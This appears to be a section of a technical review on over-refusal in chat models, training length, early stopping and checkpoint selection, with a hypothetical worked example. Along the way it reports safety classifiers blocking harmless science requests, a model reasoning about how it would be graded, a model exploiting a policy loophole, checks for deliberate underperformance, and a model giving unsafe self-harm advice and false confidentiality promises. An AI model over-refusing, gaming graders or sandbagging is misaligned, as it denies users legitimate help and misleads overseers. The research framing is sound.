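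Some refusals that users see come from separate classifiers rather than from anything the model learned. Anthropic uses such classifiers to screen requests to its Fable models, and they block some harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in the firm's main index, mostly science questions, to an older model. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic later retrained its biology classifier to allow more legitimate requests, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Outside testers of the finished product can't attribute such refusals to the model's safety training.

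### Snapshots and later fixes

Anthropic examines several snapshots of a model when it assesses dangerous capabilities, and considers trends during training as well as the final result. But most results in its system cards come from the final snapshot, so they can't show when over-refusal appeared or whether it later declined.

While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that the model increasingly speculated about how its work would be graded. Anthropic called this the most concerning trend in the training process, according to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026). *41 days*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that the model also showed unspoken reasoning about grading in about 5% of training episodes.

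Anthropic found only modest effects on the model's behavior. The amount of training did vary in this case, but the model was still learning many other things, so the trend shows that a disposition can grow during a run but doesn't show that training past a target caused the growth.

In another case, further training made no apparent difference. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which the model was supposed to refuse requests for certain modifications but found a loophole in the policy that let it help the customer. Anthropic saw this behavior at several checkpoints and removed it with instructions that stated the policy's purpose more clearly.

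Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes a check of that model in which Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts from the final model, two partly trained snapshots, and a version trained only to be helpful. Another Claude model looked for refusals and signs of deliberate underperformance. Pooling the transcripts is a reasonable way to look for hidden abilities, but it can't show how refusals changed over the training run.

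Developers often fix a finished model's behavior without retraining it. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes suggested replacing one method of self-harm with a supposedly safer one, and promised unconditionally that crisis lines were confidential. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that Anthropic addressed these problems by strengthening the system prompt on its own website, even though they had appeared mainly when other developers used the model without a system prompt. Anthropic also relied largely on system prompt changes for similar problems in Mythos 5.

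These prompt fixes are weak evidence about whether long training makes a model harder to correct. Changing a prompt is quicker and easier to undo than retraining a model, so a developer might prefer it even if more training would also work. Even a successful prompt change leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the problem can remain for people who use the model without that prompt.

### How this compares with the controlled experiments

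Developers have little commercial reason to train a second large model on neutral data as a control. They usually change the data, rewards and methods together, then compare the new model with an older one that may also have had different pretraining.

Published results for finished models could also make overtraining look rarer than it is inside companies, because a developer that finds severe over-refusal in a late checkpoint can release an earlier one or change the training without outsiders hearing about it. Accounts of failures have the opposite bias, since a company is more likely to explain a problem that users have already noticed.

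The developers' reports agree with the controlled experiments on the effect of training data. Bai and colleagues reduced exaggerated answers with more helpfulness prompts, and false refusals in *Llama 2* rose as the amount of safety data increased, while training length stayed almost constant. Both results fit the experiments in which benign examples counteracted refusals. The focus on the content of answers also agrees with Anthropic's character-training studies.

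Developers agree less about the effect of training length, because few have reported testing it. The late fall in harmlessness ratings in *Constitutional AI* came from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that supervised refusal training would cause the same decline. Anthropic could learn more without another training run by running the over-refusal tests in its system cards on the snapshots it already has and publishing the results in training order.

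## Tests of early stopping and checkpoint selection

Early stopping ends a training run once a chosen measure gets worse or stops improving. Checkpoint selection lets the run finish and then picks one of the saved copies. The result of either method depends on the measure used, and validation loss, the traditional measure, is often a poor choice for chat models.

### Validation loss and the quality of answers

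Validation loss, also called held-out loss, can rise even while most predictions improve, because a few tokens with very low predicted probability add a lot to the average. Suppose training raises the probability of 90 out of every 100 tokens from 50% to 80%, but lowers the other ten from 10% to 0.1%. The average loss rises from 0.85 to 0.89. Whether the model has become worse depends on those ten tokens. If each was only one of several good ways to continue, users would not notice the change.

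*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes fine-tuning GPT-3 for 16 epochs on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The models began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch, but longer training still improved human preference ratings and reward-model scores. OpenAI therefore chose its final supervised model by reward-model score. It started reinforcement learning from a separate model that had trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs.

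In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter model for 15 epochs on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Perplexity did not track answer quality, so they used 50 held-out prompts to pick a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. A checkpoint that gives the best answers to ordinary prompts isn't necessarily the safest. The one they picked responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

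The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss can be many epochs away from the one a judge model rates highest. In *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had its lowest held-out loss at epoch 2, but a judge model rated its answers highest at epoch 11. The ratings covered only 100 prompts. At that sample size, a win rate near 50% would have a margin of about 10 percentage points, so the best epoch could easily have been somewhat earlier or later.

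Validation loss works better for choosing a checkpoint when it measures what the developer wants. This is the case for a reward model, whose loss directly measures how well it predicts which answer people prefer. *HelpSteer3* (2025) saved a reward model every ten steps and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which came at step 80 of 94.

### Choosing where to start reinforcement learning

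Validation loss is also more useful when reinforcement learning comes next. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models on mathematics, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. In one set of Llama 3 models, the score after supervised fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Training a Mistral model for eight epochs instead of two on the same examples raised its score after supervised fine-tuning but visibly lowered its score after reinforcement learning.

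They tested two other predictors, the loss on held-out solutions and the share of problems a model solved at least once in 64 attempts. To compare the predictors, they fitted a line to half of the models and used it to predict the final scores of the other half. For the Llama models, $R^2$ was 0.57 with the ordinary score, 0.88 with the loss and 0.87 with the 64-attempt measure. Models with a higher held-out loss gained less from reinforcement learning. The loss is comparable only between models trained on the same kind of data, so they recommend the 64-attempt measure for choosing between datasets.

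This doesn't contradict the InstructGPT results, because human ratings depend only on the answers a model gives, while reinforcement learning also depends on the other answers it might have given.

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) varied only the length of supervised training. They trained two coding models on 5,000 problems at a constant learning rate, then gave each checkpoint the same 400 steps of reinforcement learning. The table shows averages over three seeds. "First try" is the share of problems solved in one attempt before reinforcement learning, and "peak" is the highest share solved within ten attempts in any test during reinforcement learning.

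| Supervised epochs | Qwen 3B: first try | Qwen 3B: peak | DeepSeek 6.7B: first try | DeepSeek 6.7B: peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 38.3% | 89.1% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% | not run | not run |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 41.3% | 88.1% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 41.3% | 88.8% |

Among the Qwen checkpoints, the one that scored best before reinforcement learning was the worst starting point for it. The choice of starting checkpoint made little difference for DeepSeek.

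Aphale and Liu explain the difference by how often reinforcement learning has anything to learn from. The method samples eight answers to each problem and compares their rewards. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, all eight answers earn the same reward with probability

$$(1-p)^8 + p^8$$

and the group then teaches the model nothing. This happens more than half the time when $p$ is below 8.3%. At its worst point, the Qwen model with 5.8 epochs solved only 2% of problems on the first try, which makes about 85% of its groups useless. DeepSeek started far above the threshold. The formula treats all problems as equally hard, and it explains why Qwen got stuck better than why its success rate fell from 19% to 2% in the first place.

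The peaks also exaggerate the practical difference. In a test with 128 samples per problem, the Qwen models solved 59.7% of problems within ten attempts when reinforcement learning started after one supervised epoch, 64.3% after 1.9 epochs and 55.3% after 5.8. The choice of checkpoint therefore made a difference of about nine percentage points. All five Qwen models did worse on this test after reinforcement learning than before it.

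Aphale and Liu suggest screening checkpoints by entropy before spending money on reinforcement learning. Lower entropy generally went with worse results, but their cutoff flagged the 1.9-epoch checkpoint they recommend and passed the 3.8-epoch checkpoint, which did worse.

*SignalReasoner* (2026) reports the same problem in a small model for wireless-signal mathematics, where the final supervised checkpoint was a noticeably worse starting point than an earlier one. Stopping too soon is also a problem. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, the gains from reinforcement learning appeared only after about 2,000 supervised steps.

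None of these studies trained on refusals. A developer planning to correct over-refusal with reinforcement learning could adapt the 64-attempt measure by sampling 64 answers to each wrongly refused prompt and counting the prompts that get at least one helpful answer.

### Comparing safety at equal ability

Researchers have proposed many methods for keeping a chat model safe during later fine-tuning, but a method can do this just by preventing the model from learning anything. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argue that safety comparisons should start from a capability goal.

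One test used SafeLoRA, which uses the difference between the weights of a chat model and its pretrained version as a guide to what keeps the model safe. When a LoRA update differs too much from that guide, SafeLoRA projects it back. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on school mathematics.

| Version | Problems solved | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
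| Ordinary LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint | 49.7% | 2.5% |

SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint had learned very little mathematics. Its most accurate checkpoint was nearly as safe and lost less than one point of accuracy. Depending on the checkpoint, SafeLoRA can therefore appear to reduce accuracy greatly or hardly at all. On science questions, SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint was both less safe and less accurate than ordinary LoRA's.

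*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports a starker case. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the same kind of mathematics, had a harmfulness score of 0.64 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.36 after fine-tuning with SafeLoRA. But the SafeLoRA model had not learned the task. It solved 13.5% of the problems, compared with 17.0% before training and 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compare the most accurate checkpoints, which can still differ in accuracy. A stricter test would set an accuracy level in advance, such as 65% of problems solved, and compare checkpoints that have just reached it. But harmful answers in their runs usually peaked early in training, so stopping as soon as the model reaches the target could mean stopping when it is least safe.

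Comparisons of refusal training recipes need the same kind of matching. A recipe that produces less over-refusal than another is an improvement only if both models refuse harmful requests about equally often.

### Stopping each dataset separately

Most training mixes contain several kinds of data, and a model can finish learning from one long before another. In *MSFT*, Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on a mix of ten question-answering datasets. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs on one set of algebra problems and after 2.75 on a set of science questions. Any single stopping point was too late for some datasets and too early for others.

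The obvious solution is to note each dataset's peak in a trial run, then train again and drop each dataset at its peak. But dropping one dataset changes when the others peak, by an average of 0.91 epochs. Koh and colleagues' method, mSFT, therefore searches as it trains:

1. Train on all the remaining datasets for a set period, testing every quarter of an epoch.
2. Find the dataset whose accuracy peaked earliest.
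3. Return to the checkpoint from that peak, drop the dataset and continue from there.

With mSFT, the six models averaged 63.7% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The simpler method, which uses a trial run, reached 63.4%, so most of the gain came from dropping datasets at different times and little from the repeated search. mSFT needed about 4.4 times as much storage, and the models usually forgot a little of what they had learned from the dropped datasets.

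The reported accuracies are probably somewhat too high because, for every method, Koh and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best score on the test set and reported that score.

The tests measured accuracy, not safety, and the rule would have to be changed for refusal training. It relies on a peak followed by a decline, but in refusal-only training the share of harmful prompts refused climbs toward 100% and stays there. A developer would have to include safe prompts that resemble harmful ones in the score for the refusal data, so that rising over-refusal lowered the score.

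### When no checkpoint is good enough

Stopping early takes little effort and saves computing time, but it limits developers to the models produced during the run. In the refusal-only run on Arabic prompts, for example, no tested checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B refused 95% of harmful prompts while refusing fewer than 20% of benign ones. A developer who needs both has to change the training.

#### Gentler settings

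The simplest change is to choose better optimization settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) challenge the belief that fine-tuning on harmless data inevitably weakens safety. They fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary instruction datasets and, by choosing better settings, such as the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps, cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful.

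They identified unsafe answers only by keyword. The figure also covers several settings at once, so it doesn't show the effect of shorter training alone.

Gentler training settings, such as a lower learning rate, help most when the original settings were too aggressive, or when a fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, as OpenAI's did in the GPT-4o experiment on insecure code. Finding these settings takes extra runs. A low learning rate may also need more steps to reach the target behavior, and it only postpones some problems, such as the over-memorization that Ruan and colleagues found.

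#### Averaging weights

Kwak and colleagues also kept a running average of the weights during training. In its usual form, the average after step $k$ is

$$\bar\theta_k = \beta\,\bar\theta_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the current weights and $\beta$ is slightly below 1. With $\beta = 0.99$, the average mostly reflects the last hundred or so steps. This smooths out noisy updates, and Kwak and colleagues report that it preserved safety better than existing methods that need extra safety data. It requires memory for another copy of the trained weights. If the weights drift steadily in one direction for thousands of steps, though, such an average will follow them only slightly behind, so it is a better remedy for noise than for a long run.

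If a model has been trained for too long, averaging its weights with the original model's can repair the damage. *When RL Fails after SFT* compared 2 and 32 epochs of supervised training on mathematics, at a constant learning rate. Reinforcement learning then raised the two-epoch model's average test score from 9.1 to 17.0, but the 32-epoch model's only from 10.0 to 14.9. When the researchers averaged the 32-epoch model's weights equally with the original model's before reinforcement learning, the final score was again 17.0.

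The repair needs the original weights, and it can weaken the trained behavior. The full method, which also resets a small share of neurons to their original values, cut the score from 10.0 to 5.4 before reinforcement learning, though the final score after reinforcement learning was 17.5. A model trained to refuse might simply become less safe if no reinforcement learning follows the repair.

#### Penalties and better data

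Regularization adds a penalty to the loss to discourage unwanted changes, such as a collapse in entropy. It works only if the penalty protects the right alternative outputs. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that rewarding entropy on every token made a model forget knowledge and explore less well. Its method, which adjusts the strength of the regularization for each token, led to larger gains in later reinforcement learning.

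Aphale and Liu got a similar result with label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for every token. On the 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint, it raised first-try success from 18.7% to 60.0% but lowered the peak during later reinforcement learning from 52.7% to 21.4%. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning also lowered the peak. They tried each remedy at only one strength and on one seed, so a better-tuned version might help.

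Of these alternatives, better data has the strongest support for reducing over-refusal. Training on matched benign examples can produce a checkpoint that no stopping rule would have found without them, but someone has to write and check the examples.

### A worked example of checkpoint selection

Suppose a developer tests five checkpoints from a refusal-training run, each on 1,000 harmful requests, 250 safe requests that look harmful, and 500 ordinary tasks. These numbers are invented.

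| Checkpoint | Harmful requests answered | Safe requests refused | Tasks done well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0% | 2.0% | 61% |
| B | 3.5% | 3.2% | 66% |
| C | 1.5% | 4.8% | 68% |
| D | 0.9% | 7.2% | 69% |
| E | 0.6% | 14.0% | 70% |

Before looking at the results, the developer decides that the model may answer at most 3% of harmful requests and refuse at most 8% of safe ones. The developer then chooses the most useful checkpoint that meets both limits. A and B answer too many harmful requests and E refuses too many safe ones, which leaves C and D. The developer chooses D because it is slightly more useful, but would have chosen E based on usefulness alone. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune the model could also limit how much safety it may lose in a short standard fine-tuning run.

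#### Allowing for noise

These rates come from limited samples. For a measured rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A refusal rate of 5% on 250 prompts therefore has a margin of about 2.7 points. D's rate of 7.2% has a margin of 3.2 points, so its true rate could be above 10%. C's true rate could be as high as 7.5%, which is within the limit. A cautious developer would choose C, or test D on more prompts. If D's rate stayed at 7.2%, the developer would need about 4,000 safe prompts to show with the same confidence that it is below 8%.

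These margins cover only the variation from the choice of prompts. A new training seed could shift the rates by several more points, which matters more for judging whether the training recipe works in general than for deciding whether a particular checkpoint is fit to use.

#### Picking the best of many

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score also tends to overstate how good that checkpoint is, because the best score is usually partly due to luck. If 20 checkpoints all truly refused 5% of safe requests, and each was tested on its own random 250 prompts, the lowest measured rate would average about 2.6%. With five checkpoints, it would average about 3.5%. The effect is smaller when all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, since neighboring checkpoints tend to make the same mistakes.

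Twenty is a realistic number of checkpoints to choose from. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried four LoRA settings for five epochs each, picked the most accurate checkpoint, and reported the same accuracy they had used to pick it.

The remedy is to choose a checkpoint with one set of prompts and then test it once on a fresh set. If it fails and the developer turns to the runner-up, the fresh set has become part of the selection, so the runner-up needs a new set of its own.

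#### When a difference is small enough to ignore

D did one point better than C on ordinary tasks. Suppose D alone did well on 20 of the 500 tasks and C alone on 15. The 95% interval for D's lead then runs from −1.3 to 3.3 points. The interval includes zero, but that by itself doesn't show that C and D are equally useful, because the interval from a small enough test would almost always include zero.

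The developer can deal with this by setting an equivalence margin in advance, which is the smallest difference that would matter, say 4 points. The whole interval lies between −4 and 4, so C and D count as equally useful, and the developer can choose C because it over-refuses less. With a margin of 2 points, the result would be inconclusive and the developer would need more tasks.

A claim that extra training changed nothing needs the same kind of test. In the political refusal run, over-refusal changed less over the last eight epochs than it could between repeats of one recipe. This comparison can rule out a very large late change, but it can't show that the change was smaller than, for example, 3 points.
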